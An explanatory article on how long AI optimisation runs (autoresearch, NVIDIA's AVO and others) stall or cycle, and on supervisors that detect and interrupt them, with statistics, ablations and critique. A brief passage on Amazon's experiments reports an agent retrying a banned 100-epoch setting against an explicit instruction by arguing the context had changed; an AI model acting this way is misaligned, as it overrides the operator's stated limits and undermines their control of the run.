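# Stalls and unproductive cycles in long AI optimisation runs, and the supervisors that interrupt them

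## How long optimisation runs work and how they get stuck

In an optimisation run, an AI agent repeatedly changes an artefact and submits it for scoring, aiming to raise the score. The agent is a language model that can edit files and execute programs. The artefact is usually code, such as a script that trains a neural network or a routine for a graphics processor. A separate program, the evaluator, checks whether each candidate is valid and scores it. Engineers now leave such runs unattended for hours or days. Long runs often start well and then stop producing improvements, while the agent keeps using compute. Sometimes no further improvement is possible. In other cases the agent has run out of ideas for its current approach, or it keeps making edits that fail. Developers have therefore begun to add a supervisor, which is a rule, a program or a second model that monitors the run and can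 interrupt or redirect it. A supervisor is only useful if it can tell these situations apart, which is difficult because they look similar from the outside.

### The basic loop

The loop is easiest to see in *autoresearch*, a small code repository that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. In it, an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model overnight on a single graphics processor. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and can change anything in it. It does not edit `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and evaluation code. A human writes the agent's instructions in plain language in a third file, `program.md`.

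In each attempt, meaning one candidate submitted to the evaluator, the agent changes `train.py` and the script trains a model for exactly five minutes. The evaluation code then measures validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, so "raising the score" here means reducing this number. If the number falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next attempt; otherwise, it discards the change. The fixed training time makes large and small models comparable and allows about twelve attempts an hour, or a hundred in a night.

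Most attempts in an optimisation run fail, but the run can still be well worth doing. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, in which it conducted 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, or about 3%. Together, those changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

The rule for keeping a change needs some care, because two training runs of nearly the same code rarely produce exactly the same number. A loop that keeps every apparent gain will sometimes save a lucky measurement. The best so far, the highest-scoring valid candidate on record, then looks better than it is, and later candidates that are just as good count as failures. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, who rebuilt autoresearch in order to study it over hundreds of iterations, write the rule with a margin. If *P* is the current program, *e* an edit and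 *m* the measured score, the loop keeps the edit when

m(P with e) − m(P) > ε,

where ε is an allowance for noise. A large ε protects against luck but throws away small real gains, and so lengthens the stretches in which nothing seems to happen.

### From writing candidates to choosing what to try

Autoresearch works on one current program. Evolutionary search with language models, the older approach, keeps a population of scored programs. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the best-known systems of this type, the surrounding software picks one or more parents from the population, a language model writes a new variant of them, the evaluator scores it, and the software updates the population. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a system that NVIDIA built to speed up graphics-processor code, express this as

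Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)),

where *P* is now the whole population with its scores. The language model does only the Generate step. It produces one output per call and cannot test its own work before handing it over. In their own system they replace the right-hand side with Agent(P, K, f): a coding agent that has the earlier solutions, a library of reference material *K* and the scoring function *f*, and that decides for itself what to read, what to edit and when to run a test.

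An agent that picks its own next step lacks the outside push that a fixed pipeline gets from its parent-selection rule. That rule considers diversity as well as score, so it moves the search around regardless of what the model would have chosen. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, a framework for long-running coding agents, note that agents with this freedom can slip into micro-optimisations instead of trying new ideas. Agents also make the record harder to read. Dozens of edits, failed tests and repairs may precede one saved version, and a supervisor that sees only saved versions gets no information until that version appears.

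### Plateaus, stalls and cycles

A plateau is a stretch of attempts with no new best score. The score log shows a plateau but not its cause. Possible causes include a stall, an unproductive cycle, slow progress, and a real limit.

The terms "stall" and "unproductive cycle" come from Chen and colleagues. An agent stalls when it has exhausted its current line of exploration. An unproductive cycle is a series of edits that repeats or undoes earlier work, or keeps failing in the same way, without raising the score. A stalled agent needs a new direction, whereas an agent in a cycle may need only a reminder of what it has already tried, or a block on trying it again.

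Both stalls and cycles appear in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes more than 220 autoresearch-style experiments run at Amazon over twelve weeks, on two systems that support book recommendations. One system groups similar books into clusters, and its main score, weighted coherence, measures how alike the books in a cluster are. The engineers' hand-tuned version had reached 0.348. In one run the agent stalled when five consecutive attempts to improve a previous architecture scored within 0.008 of each other, which is within noise. The agent also got into a cycle on the same system, trying 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at least six times across several runs. This made the model overfit, but each time the agent argued that the context was now different. Chandran and colleagues blame limited context, the lack of a lasting record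 of failures, and a tendency to rationalise. Rationalising was probably more important here than the other two, since `program.md` already contained an explicit instruction not to test 100 epochs again.

Slow progress is harmless because the agent is on a good line and has simply not found the next improvement yet. At a real limit, no further improvement is possible, but a run can hardly ever establish this from its own record. Qu and colleagues report results on a kernel-engineering task, published by Anthropic, that aims to complete a computation in as few processor cycles as possible. A single agent reached 1,350 cycles, slightly better than the previous best known result of 1,363, but four agents working together reached 1,103, so the single agent had not reached the problem's limit. The evidence from the Amazon campaign suggests a real limit. Its book-clustering system had to satisfy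 three quality criteria at once, and none of 15 runs, totalling over 150 iterations, succeeded. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria inherently conflict, which is a reasonable reading, though repeated failures by one kind of agent cannot prove it.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes the usual remedy for restarts and network failures in agents that work for days. The software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds the state from the record. This restores a run that crashed, but it doesn't help one that is still running without making progress. An agent that was stalled before the crash will be in the same stall after it.

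An infrastructure failure can look like a plateau. In one Amazon run, 11 of 30 iterations failed in a row before a human stepped in, because the evaluator could not process an enlarged batch within its 600-second limit. Chandran and colleagues class this as an infrastructure failure, but a program that counts attempts without a new best would register a plateau. Advice to try a new research direction would have been useless, because the evaluator had not scored the ideas in those iterations. A supervisor therefore needs to know whether an attempt scored badly or received no score.

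Some agents also just stop. A supervisor can make them resume searching, but it can't guarantee a better result. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes two runs in which an external loop pushed an idle agent to continue. In the first, the extra search still ended with the original baseline as the answer.

### Why a run of failures is weak evidence

Suppose that each attempt gives a new best with probability *q*, and that attempts are independent. Then the probability of *k* failures in a row is

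(1 − q)^k.

This is the chance that a healthy run goes *k* attempts without improving. A supervisor that acts after *k* failures in a row has a patience of *k*. The formula therefore gives the chance that the supervisor raises a false alarm during any one wait for an improvement.

NVIDIA's AVO agent saved 40 versions while exploring over 500 directions, which puts *q* at about 0.08. This overstates *q*, since the system also saves versions that only match the best. At that rate, an agent with nothing wrong has a 19% chance of failing twenty times in a row while waiting for its next improvement, so a run with forty such waits would contain seven or eight of these streaks on average. With a patience of five, the chance of reaching the limit depends almost entirely on *q*. On the kernel task in CORAL, one agent improved its best in 24 of 56 evaluations, or 43%, which gives a 6% chance of five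 failures in a row. The group of four agents improved in 54 of 596, or 9%, which gives a 62% chance.

| Source of the success rate | q | 5 failures in a row | 20 failures in a row | Patience that brings the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 24/56 | 6% | under 0.01% | 6 |
| CORAL, four agents | 54/596 | 62% | 15% | 32 |
| AVO | 40/500 | 66% | 19% | 36 |
| Karpathy's two-day run | 20/700 | 87% | 56% | 104 |

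The last column comes from solving (1 − q)^k < 0.05 for *k*, so for Karpathy's run, a whole night of about a hundred failures would be only mildly surprising.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right depends on how common dead ends are. If one in ten of an agent's lines of work is a dead end, where no improvement is possible, and the other nine have *q* = 0.08, then after twenty failures the chance that the agent is on a dead end is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19), or about 37%. Most interruptions at that point would therefore stop a line that could still improve. If half of all lines are dead ends, the chance after twenty failures is 84%. Someone who sets a supervisor's patience in advance does not know how common dead ends will be.

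All of these numbers are illustrations, because real attempts are not independent and *q* is not constant. An agent's attempts build on one another and share its current beliefs about the problem, so failures cluster. *q* also falls as a run goes on, because the easy improvements are found first. This may partly explain why the four CORAL agents, which got much further than the single agent, succeeded so much less often per evaluation. The agent's judgement can weaken too. *Rehearse* (2026), a study of three autoresearch loops with 4,000 training runs in all, measured how well agents predict which candidates will work before running them. It found a late phase in which these predictions become less accurate, though the agent keeps making nearly as many. A patience that suits the first hour of a run will therefore raise more false alarms in the tenth, when real stalls are also more likely.

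### What classical optimisation worked out

Theorists of evolutionary algorithms have studied the same problem in a setting where it has an exact answer. Rajabi and Witt (2020), in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, proposed a mechanism called stagnation detection. The underlying algorithm tries to maximise a function of a string of *n* bits by flipping a few bits at random and keeping the result if it is no worse. It gets stuck at a local optimum, a string that can be improved only by changing several bits at once. The mechanism counts steps without improvement, and when the count passes a threshold, it raises the expected number of flipped bits by one. Any improvement resets both the count and the expected number of flipped bits.

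The arithmetic is simplest in a version that flips exactly *s* bits, which Rajabi and Witt analysed a year later in *Stagnation Detection with Randomized Local Search* (2021). There are C(n, s) ways to choose *s* bits out of *n*. If at least one of them leads to an improvement, each step finds an improvement with probability at least 1/C(n, s), so the chance of missing it for C(n, s) · ln R steps in a row is at most 1/R, where the user picks *R*. With 100 bits and *R* = 1,000, the algorithm moves from one flipped bit to two after 691 steps without an improvement, and to three after about 34,000 more. This is the (1 − q)^k formula from the previous section, but here counting the choices gives the smallest possible *q*. No one can count the edits open to an agent that rewrites a program, or calculate its chance of writing the right one, so people set the patience of today's systems by experience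 and guesswork.

Even with exact numbers, the simple 2021 algorithm may never finish if it gives up on the right number of bits too early, so Rajabi and Witt added a variant that keeps returning to smaller changes after trying larger ones. Responding to every plateau with a bigger jump can also be far slower than ordinary random mutation. Rajabi and Witt built a problem that ordinary mutation solves in polynomial time with high probability but that takes their bit-flipping method exponential time.

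Restarting is an older remedy that doesn't require detecting a stall. In *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied programs that always return a correct answer but take a random amount of time, so an unlucky run can last almost indefinitely. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart every run after the same fixed time. They proved that if it is unknown, using cut-offs in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on takes at most a logarithmic factor longer than that strategy. The proof assumes that each restart is an independent draw. This is doubtful for a coding agent, because the same model with the same instructions may well repeat the same steps. A clean restart also discards whatever the agent had learned.

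### What a supervisor has to settle

The score log is the easiest thing for a supervisor to monitor, but it shows only plateaus. He and colleagues found that checking for repetition by comparing the text of successive edits can miss a search that is narrowing. Over 500 iterations on four language-processing tasks, the wording of accepted edits stayed about as varied as it had been at the start. But when the researchers grouped one-sentence descriptions of each edit's purpose, the number of distinct groups fell by 50 to 70%. The agent was editing different lines of code to make the same few kinds of change. Scores were still rising, so this was not yet an unproductive cycle as defined above, but a monitor that compared only text would have given no warning of one.

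In the Amazon system whose iterations take 9 to 19 hours, a second model steps in when the best score has risen by less than a set fraction over the last five iterations. Five iterations take two to four days there, compared with 25 minutes in autoresearch. Waiting for the 36 failures that the table gives for *q* = 0.08 would take two to four weeks, in a campaign that lasted twelve weeks and covered six runs. Teams with long iterations therefore have to act on little evidence and accept that they will interrupt some runs that are not stuck, while teams with short iterations can wait for more evidence.

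A supervisor may intervene just by sending the agent a message. Amazon's second model sends one strategic directive, while the supervisor in AVO reviews the whole run and suggests several directions. Stronger measures include undoing recent steps, restarting from an earlier version and ending the run. A message does little harm if the alarm was false, but the agent may ignore it. A forced restart can destroy work that was close to succeeding.

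The written ban on 100 epochs was only an instruction, and the agent argued its way around it. An agent cannot do that with a filter built into the loop. One such filter, tested by He and colleagues, compares each proposed edit with the last 200 accepted edits and rejects close matches in meaning before they use any compute. But because it compares proposals only with accepted edits, it would not have stopped the 100-epoch retries, none of which had succeeded. Hard rules also bind when they are mistaken. The agent's excuse that the context was now different is sometimes true, because an idea that failed early in a run may work later, once the program around it has changed.

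## NVIDIA's seven-day kernel search and its supervisor

AVO, short for Agentic Variation Operators, worked for seven days without human help on one of the most heavily tuned pieces of code in AI. A supervisor redirected its agent when progress stopped. Chen and colleagues first described the run in March 2026. In November they added appendices with an ablation, which compared searches with and without the supervisor. Without it, the final code took 88% longer to run on one task and 48% longer on another. Each difference comes from a single pair of runs.

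### What the agent had to speed up

The run's target was an attention kernel. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, divided among thousands of threads. Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others. Every token *i* has a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, all of them lists of numbers. Leaving out a scaling constant, the kernel computes the weights

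w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

and then, for each token *i*, the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j. In causal attention a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the kernel masks the rest.

The table of weights grows with the square of the text's length, so fast kernels never store it in full. They go through the keys in blocks and keep a running total. They subtract the largest score so far from each score to stop the exponentials from overflowing. When a later block contains a larger score, they have to rescale the total.

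Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in attention, but it no longer limits the speed. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) explain in *FlashAttention-4* that NVIDIA's B200 chip multiplies matrices 2.25 times as fast as the older H100, but has no more units for computing exponentials and no more shared-memory bandwidth than the H100. Their FlashAttention-4 kernel computes some of the exponentials with ordinary arithmetic instead and skips small rescalings, reaching up to 71% of the chip's peak speed. NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, has since adopted many of the same techniques and runs at a similar speed. A search that tries to beat these two has few easy gains left, and a plateau near their speed could be a real limit.

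### The rule for saving a version

AVO's formula is Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f). *P* holds every saved version with its score, and *K* contains programming manuals, the chip's specifications and the source code of FlashAttention-4. The function *f* compares a candidate's output with a reference and measures its throughput on each test configuration. A single Vary step can include many rounds of writing, compiling and testing.

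A candidate with wrong output scores zero, however fast it is. The system commits a candidate (saves it as a new version) only if its output is correct and its throughput at least equals the best so far. Accepting ties lets the agent save a reorganisation that doesn't raise throughput but makes a later gain possible.

The rule gives no such help to a rewrite that starts out slower. In *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a different team gave agents a performance goal but no kernel-specific tools or instructions. One agent had got its kernel down to 154 microseconds when it rewrote the main routine for a newer type of instruction. The first version of the rewrite took 235 microseconds, but by the end of the 8.9-hour run it took about 96. AVO's rule would not have saved the 235-microsecond version, so AVO's agent would have had to keep working on the rewrite within one step until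 it was no longer slower than the old kernel.

The lucky measurements described earlier can still pass a noise margin. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an autonomous kernel agent in AVO's style that promoted a candidate only if its gain exceeded a 3% noise margin. Its final champion was byte-for-byte identical to a candidate from eight steps earlier. The system promoted it because one of 54 repeat measurements of the same code exceeded the margin by chance.

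### Forty versions in seven days

Over the seven days, AVO tried 500 directions and saved 40 versions, or about one direction every 20 minutes and one version every four hours. On a B200, its kernels were up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. These are the best results among the tested configurations, which covered four text lengths with and without causal masking. The agent then took another 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant in which several queries share one set of keys and values. The adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

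Chen, Peng and colleagues independently timed AVO's released kernels, and their measurements support the result. The kernels were 18% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, a larger gain than NVIDIA reported, probably because the workloads and timing method differed. Average gains were smaller on input sizes that the search had never scored.

Throughput rose in jumps. The five largest came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33, and between them the agent refined details without measurably changing throughput. The third and fourth jumps were ten versions apart, or about 42 hours at the run's average pace. A supervisor that intervened after a few hours without improvement would have interrupted this successful run many times, which is the false-alarm problem described in the previous section.

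Chen and colleagues explain three of the jumps in detail. Up to version 19, the kernel checked in every block whether the running total needed rescaling, and skipped the multiplication if it did not. The check saved arithmetic but forced the threads to wait for one another. In version 20 the agent removed the check, so the kernel always multiplies, by 1 if no rescaling is needed. This raised throughput by 8.1% without masking and 1.6% with it. In version 30 the agent let one group of threads start correcting the first of two results while the chip was still computing the second, which raised throughput by 1.1% without masking and 0.4% with it.

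The jump at version 33 depended on the one at version 30. It came from reallocating registers, the small, very fast storage slots that hold the numbers a thread is working on. Each processing unit has a fixed total of 2,048, counted per warp, a group of 32 threads that run in step. Version 32 gave 192 to each of eight softmax warps, 80 to each of four correction warps and 48 to each of the remaining four. The correction warps ran out and spilled numbers into slower memory. The agent changed the split to 184, 88 and 56, which uses the same total, and gained 2.1% without masking and about nothing with it. The extra registers helped because, since version 30, the rest of the kernel had been waiting on the correction warps. The same split might have gained little a few versions earlier, and if the agent had tried it then, a hard rule against retrying failed ideas could have prevented this jump.

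### What the supervisor does

When the supervisor detects a stall or an unproductive cycle, it reviews the whole trajectory of the search, which the agent already has on record, and proposes several new directions. According to an NVIDIA blog post of August 2026, the main agent decided what to inspect, change and test, and the supervisor stepped in only when the search had levelled off. A separate memory kept earlier code, scores, compiler messages and profiler output so that the agent could resume without reconstructing them.

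In the ablation runs, Chen and colleagues found three recurring kinds of episode that triggered the supervisor. They describe each kind in only a phrase, so the examples here come from elsewhere in their paper, from other kernel projects or from ordinary kernel programming.

One form is a chain of compilation errors, in which each repair exposes another error. Suppose the agent enlarges the block of keys that the kernel processes at once. The compiler rejects the code because an array no longer has the right shape. Once the agent corrects the array, the compiler rejects an instruction that expects a different memory layout. The agent changes the layout, and the kernel then needs more shared memory than the chip has. The score stays at zero throughout. Since every error message is new, a check for repeated messages would miss the problem, and ordinary debugging looks the same until it succeeds.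 Older systems could not get stuck this way. According to lecture notes from the University of Virginia, the language model in AlphaEvolve cannot iterate on a failure, so a candidate that does not compile is lost. AVO's agent can keep trying to repair the code, and may spend hours doing so.

In the second form, the agent alternates between candidates that are fast but wrong and candidates that are correct but slow. Version 20 shows how this could happen. The agent removed the check and also replaced a memory fence, which makes threads wait until all their writes to memory have finished, with a lighter one that only keeps the writes in order. The lighter fence was safe because, with the check gone, all threads in a warp followed the same path. An agent that changed only the fence could have produced a faster kernel with wrong results, restored the old fence to correct them, and then tried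 the lighter one again for its speed. The agent can escape this cycle by making both changes together, as with the local optima in the previous section.

In the third form, the kernel loses throughput to register pressure or reduced parallelism. Many optimisations keep more numbers in registers to avoid fetching them again. Past a certain point the threads spill, as in version 32, or the chip can run fewer of them at once. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel for sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens. The kernel used about 192 registers per thread, so the chip could keep only about 10% of its possible threads active. It also lacked parallelism when the input was one token, launching only four blocks of threads on a chip with 148 processing units. An agent in this state gets correct code and a valid score every time, but each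 change that ought to help makes the kernel slower.

The first two forms do not appear in the list of saved versions, so AVO's supervisor must also read the agent's activity within a step.

Luo and colleagues gave the supervisor's job to people, who redirected the team of agents when it got stuck but did not review or edit the kernel code. Most of the failures they saw differed from AVO's. Agents kept making small changes after progress had levelled off, and they seldom looked for outside references. Both are stalls, in which the code works but the agent does not look far enough for its next idea. Agents also undid good changes when an unrelated bug made a test fail, which resembles AVO's oscillation. None of AVO's three forms of failure is simply a shortage of ideas. The difference may come from the tasks or from what each team was looking for. It matters for the design of an intervention,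 because an agent that is one repair away from a working kernel may do better to finish the repair than to follow a new direction.

### Switching the supervisor off

For the ablation, Chen and colleagues chose two tasks from FlashInfer-Bench, a public collection of kernel problems. The first, GQA decode, ran on an H100 and is grouped-query attention at the stage when a model generates text one token at a time. The second, FP8 MoE, ran on a B200 and is a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks and here computes with 8-bit numbers. Each search had 24 hours. The researchers removed either the supervisor or the knowledge base *K*, and kept the model, tools, compiler, tests and chip the same. The table gives the final kernel's running time in microseconds.

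| Configuration | GQA decode | FP8 MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Full AVO | 18.39 | 327.16 |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 | 484.01 |
| Without the knowledge base | 18.84 | 373.69 |

Compared with the unsupervised result, the supervisor cut the running time by 46.8% on GQA decode and 32.4% on FP8 MoE. The knowledge base, which contains manuals and expert source code, cut it by only 2.4% and 12.5%. One plausible reason for the smaller gain is that a current model already knows much of what the manuals contain.

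Oliaro and colleagues reached a similar view of reference material with their own AVO-style agent. Reference text filled 37% of a typical prompt, but 82% of what the agent read through its own tool calls was its own kernel. It looked up documentation 92 times and mostly used the results to justify leaving the code unchanged.

### How much the ablation proves

The comparison is well controlled, but Chen and colleagues ran each configuration only once per task. If the supervisor had no effect, the supervised run would still finish ahead on a given task half the time, and on both tasks a quarter of the time. Finishing ahead is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor helps. The size of the gaps matters more, but how surprising they are depends on how much two runs of the same system usually differ.

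Runs of language-model agents differ a good deal even under identical settings. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 agent runs, in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Benchmark scores like these combine results from many tasks, so good and bad luck partly cancel out. A single kernel search has no such averaging, and one good idea can change its result substantially, as happened with version 20.

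AVO's appendices give a rough indication of how much results vary between runs. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues ran eight separate searches on GQA decode for 32 hours each, and the best reached 15.54 microseconds. The full system in the ablation reached 18.39, which is 18% slower. Some of that difference is due to the eight extra hours and some to picking the best of eight. If ordinary variation is about this large, the 88% gap on GQA decode is too big to be chance, and the 48% gap on FP8 MoE probably is too. The 2% and 14% slowdowns from removing the knowledge base could be chance.

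Another comparison in the appendices fits poorly with the ablation. Chen and colleagues ran AVO against three evolutionary systems, K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, giving each about 11 hours per task on an H100. On GQA decode, AVO beat the strongest, K-Search, by 33%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the variation operator, the agent that chooses its own steps. But removing the supervisor on that task made the result 88% slower. If the two experiments are comparable, AVO without its supervisor would have produced a slower kernel than K-Search despite having twice as much time. Either much of AVO's lead came from the supervisor or the unsupervised run was unlucky, and three or four more runs would have shown which.

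Even if the effect is real, the ablation does not show which part of the supervisor produced it. Chen and colleagues publish neither the rule that triggers an intervention nor the number of interventions. The supervisor might help because it recognises when the agent is stuck, because its suggestions are good, or because any interruption makes the agent stop and reconsider. Sending a generic reminder every few hours would have tested the last possibility. The budget also limited hours rather than model calls, so the supervised runs may have used more computation.

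The missing comparison with restarts matters because simple methods have matched or beaten complicated ones before. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two basic procedures on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. One procedure asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other generated programs in rounds, showed the model a random selection of earlier ones that worked, and could start again from scratch after a few rounds. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Neither procedure detects stalls. AVO did much better than ShinkaEvolve on kernels, so this result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows why a supervisor should be compared with simple alternatives such as restarts, as well as with no supervisor.

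Restarts do not always help either. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a study of AI systems that run on personal devices, a strong model searched for good configurations of a weaker one and stopped after a set period without improvement. Taking the best of five independent searches improved accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points over a single search, less than the typical 1.4-point variation between searches with different random seeds. Restarts help most when results depend heavily on an early choice. This may well be true of kernel searches, where an agent can spend days refining a poor overall design.

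### Detection without a good direction

Oliaro and colleagues' AVO-style agent made all of its progress in its first 35 steps. Over the next 98 steps, its plateau detector repeatedly flagged the stall, and the software opened new branches for a rewrite. It opened 37 in all, 36 of them from the same earlier step. But every candidate after step 35 was a local edit of the same design. The agent's final kernel ran at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, the expert kernel for the H100's generation of chips.

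The agent's memory made matters worse. One note recorded that a configuration had hit a definitive hardware limit, although FlashAttention-3 does not hit it. Each new session of the agent received this conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and nothing in the system checked it. NVIDIA presents AVO's persistent memory as a way to avoid repeated work, and it probably is, but a supervisor that reads the same record can make the same mistakes.

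In a second experiment, the same researchers used a loop closer to AVO's, with a strategist that reviewed the trajectory and wrote questions to direct the next round. The starting kernel ran at 0.29 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. It reached 0.68 times after one round and 0.78 after three more, then stopped improving. The strategist had read the full trajectory, but the trajectory contained only work on the kernel, and all the strategist's directions had concerned the kernel too. Then the researchers asked the agent where the time was going. It measured the whole call for the first time and found that the CPU was copying data while the GPU waited. Removing that delay recovered the remaining 22 percentage points.

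This evidence comes from one run with a strategist that Oliaro and colleagues wrote themselves, so it doesn't show that NVIDIA's supervisor has the same blind spot. But any supervisor that draws its suggestions from the run's history could have it.

### Stronger models and the need for a supervisor

Some agents now leave plateaus without help from a supervisor. Before the slow rewrite described above, Chen, Peng and colleagues' agent had spent more than two hours getting from 165 to 154 microseconds. It then concluded that its current instructions were near the limit of the chip's memory bandwidth and switched to the newer ones. In another of their runs, more than a dozen versions over 1.4 hours brought the time down only from about 1,320 to 1,278 microseconds. The agent then wrote small test programs and found that two operations were competing for one buffer. Giving one of them its own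 buffer cut the time to 1,166 microseconds. The researchers selected both cases, and both ended well.

Chen, Peng and colleagues argue that developers should test any added machinery against an agent that has the same model and only a goal, and repeat the test when the model changes. They did this for KDA-0.5, a specialised system for writing kernels. When the kernel had to handle only one input size, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 1.18 times the speed of the reference kernels on its own and 1.12 times within KDA-0.5. But when one run had to cover every input size, KDA-0.5 made the kernels 1.72 times as fast with the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.37 times as fast with Fable 5.1.

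KDA-0.5 differs from AVO, and no one has published the same test for AVO's supervisor. On AVO's target, attention without training gradients, the goal-only agents reached 0.77 times the speed of FlashAttention-4, compared with 1.18 times for AVO's kernels, but those agents ran for hours, while AVO ran for a week. The 24-hour ablation used one model throughout, so the differences it found may be smaller with a model that is better at detecting its own dead ends.

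NVIDIA has since tried the AVO agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Using Claude Opus 5, the agent completed all 183 levels of the public set, while the organisation behind the benchmark reports a score of about 30% for the model by itself. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the two setups differed in many ways. It also did not test the supervisor separately.

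### Eight searches that share their results

The experiment with eight searches tested another way to get past a plateau. In one arm, eight copies of AVO worked separately, each on its own lineage. In the other, the eight pooled their versions and measurements every four hours. Both arms ran for 32 hours per task, with the same model, prompts and starting point. The tasks were GQA decode and the decode and prefill stages of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores keys and values in compressed form. During prefill, a model reads its prompt. Times are again in microseconds.

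| Arm | GQA decode | MLA decode | MLA prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight isolated searches | 15.54 | 20.58 | 32.90 |
| Eight searches that share results | 14.65 | 17.98 | 31.57 |
| Reduction | 5.7% | 12.6% | 4.0% |

The isolated arm amounts to eight restarts run in parallel, with the best result kept. It is the closest the AVO study comes to the missing restart comparison, and sharing beat it on all three tasks. But all eight searches used the full system, so the experiment doesn't show how well eight unsupervised searches would have done. If unsupervised results vary widely, the best of eight might have come close to the supervised 18.39 on GQA decode, using eight times the compute.

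Chen and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report only the best of the eight isolated searches, and without the other seven, we can't tell whether a gain of 4% or 6% is larger than the usual variation between groups of eight. The 12.6% gain on MLA decode is more convincing. These gains are also in the same direction as the CORAL result in the previous section.

Sharing can help a stuck search because another lineage may already have solved its problem. For instance, an agent that keeps switching between two fences could open a version in which another lineage had changed the fence and the check together. The agent also receives working code with a measured score, which is easier to trust than a suggestion. Because the lineages share their work every four hours regardless of progress, no one has to define a stall or decide how long to wait before intervening. However, sharing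 requires eight graphics processors instead of one, and all eight lineages may adopt the same leading design and then get stuck on it together.

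## What recorded runs show about wasted edits

It isn't clear how much time AVO loses to its three forms of stagnation, but two other teams have measured waste in complete records of runs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) found that about 30% of the lines an evolutionary search run added repeated or closely resembled lines it had deleted earlier. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) studied coding agents that work at a command line. In failed runs, these agents wasted the most steps on repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all the steps they took after their runs were lost.

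### EvoTrace and EvoReplay

Pelleriti and colleagues released their records in May 2026 as a dataset called EvoTrace. It contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each, from four evolutionary frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Five language models wrote the edits. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical constructions, such as packing circles, and ten are programming-contest problems in which better solutions score higher. For every program, EvoTrace stores the source code, the parent program, the exact prompt the model received, the evaluator's output and the environment needed to score the program again.

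EvoReplay, the software released with the dataset, uses this record to rebuild the program and its prompt from any point in a run, make one controlled change and score the result with the original evaluator. It can adjust the program's constants, remove a component or give the same prompt to a different model. The main published results come from adjusting constants and resending the original prompt.

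In the prompt test, EvoReplay took the prompts from 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and sent each one ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. That figure compares whole scores, not improvements over the parent program. If the parent already had 90% of the original's score, a replay at 76% was worse than the parent. Pelleriti and colleagues are therefore too generous in concluding that the gain is broadly reproducible. A supervisor that undoes a good step can't count on getting it back by sending the same prompt again.

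### Which edits raised the score

A language model labelled every edit in EvoTrace with one or more of nine types. Two thirds of the edits received at least two labels.

| Edit type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings and leaves the algorithm alone |
| Local refinement | Adjusts an existing routine without changing its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different approach |
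| Composition | Adds a new component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a defect |
| Pruning | Removes a feature or phase |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues report odds ratios, meaning the odds that an edit with a given label raised the score, divided by the odds for edits without that label. The ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. They conclude from this that most of the gains came from a few rare types of edit.

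The odds ratios don't establish that, because they measure how often an edit helped, not how much it added. The highest ratio, for external dependency edits, is also the least reliable. It is based on 104 of about 10,500 edits, and external dependency is the only label on which the model and a human annotator didn't agree adequately. In Pelleriti and colleagues' example, the edit replaces a placeholder comment with more than a hundred lines of working code. Almost any working program would probably have raised that score, with or without a new library. The results for efficiency and architectural changes are based on 464 and 1,075 edits and are more reliable.

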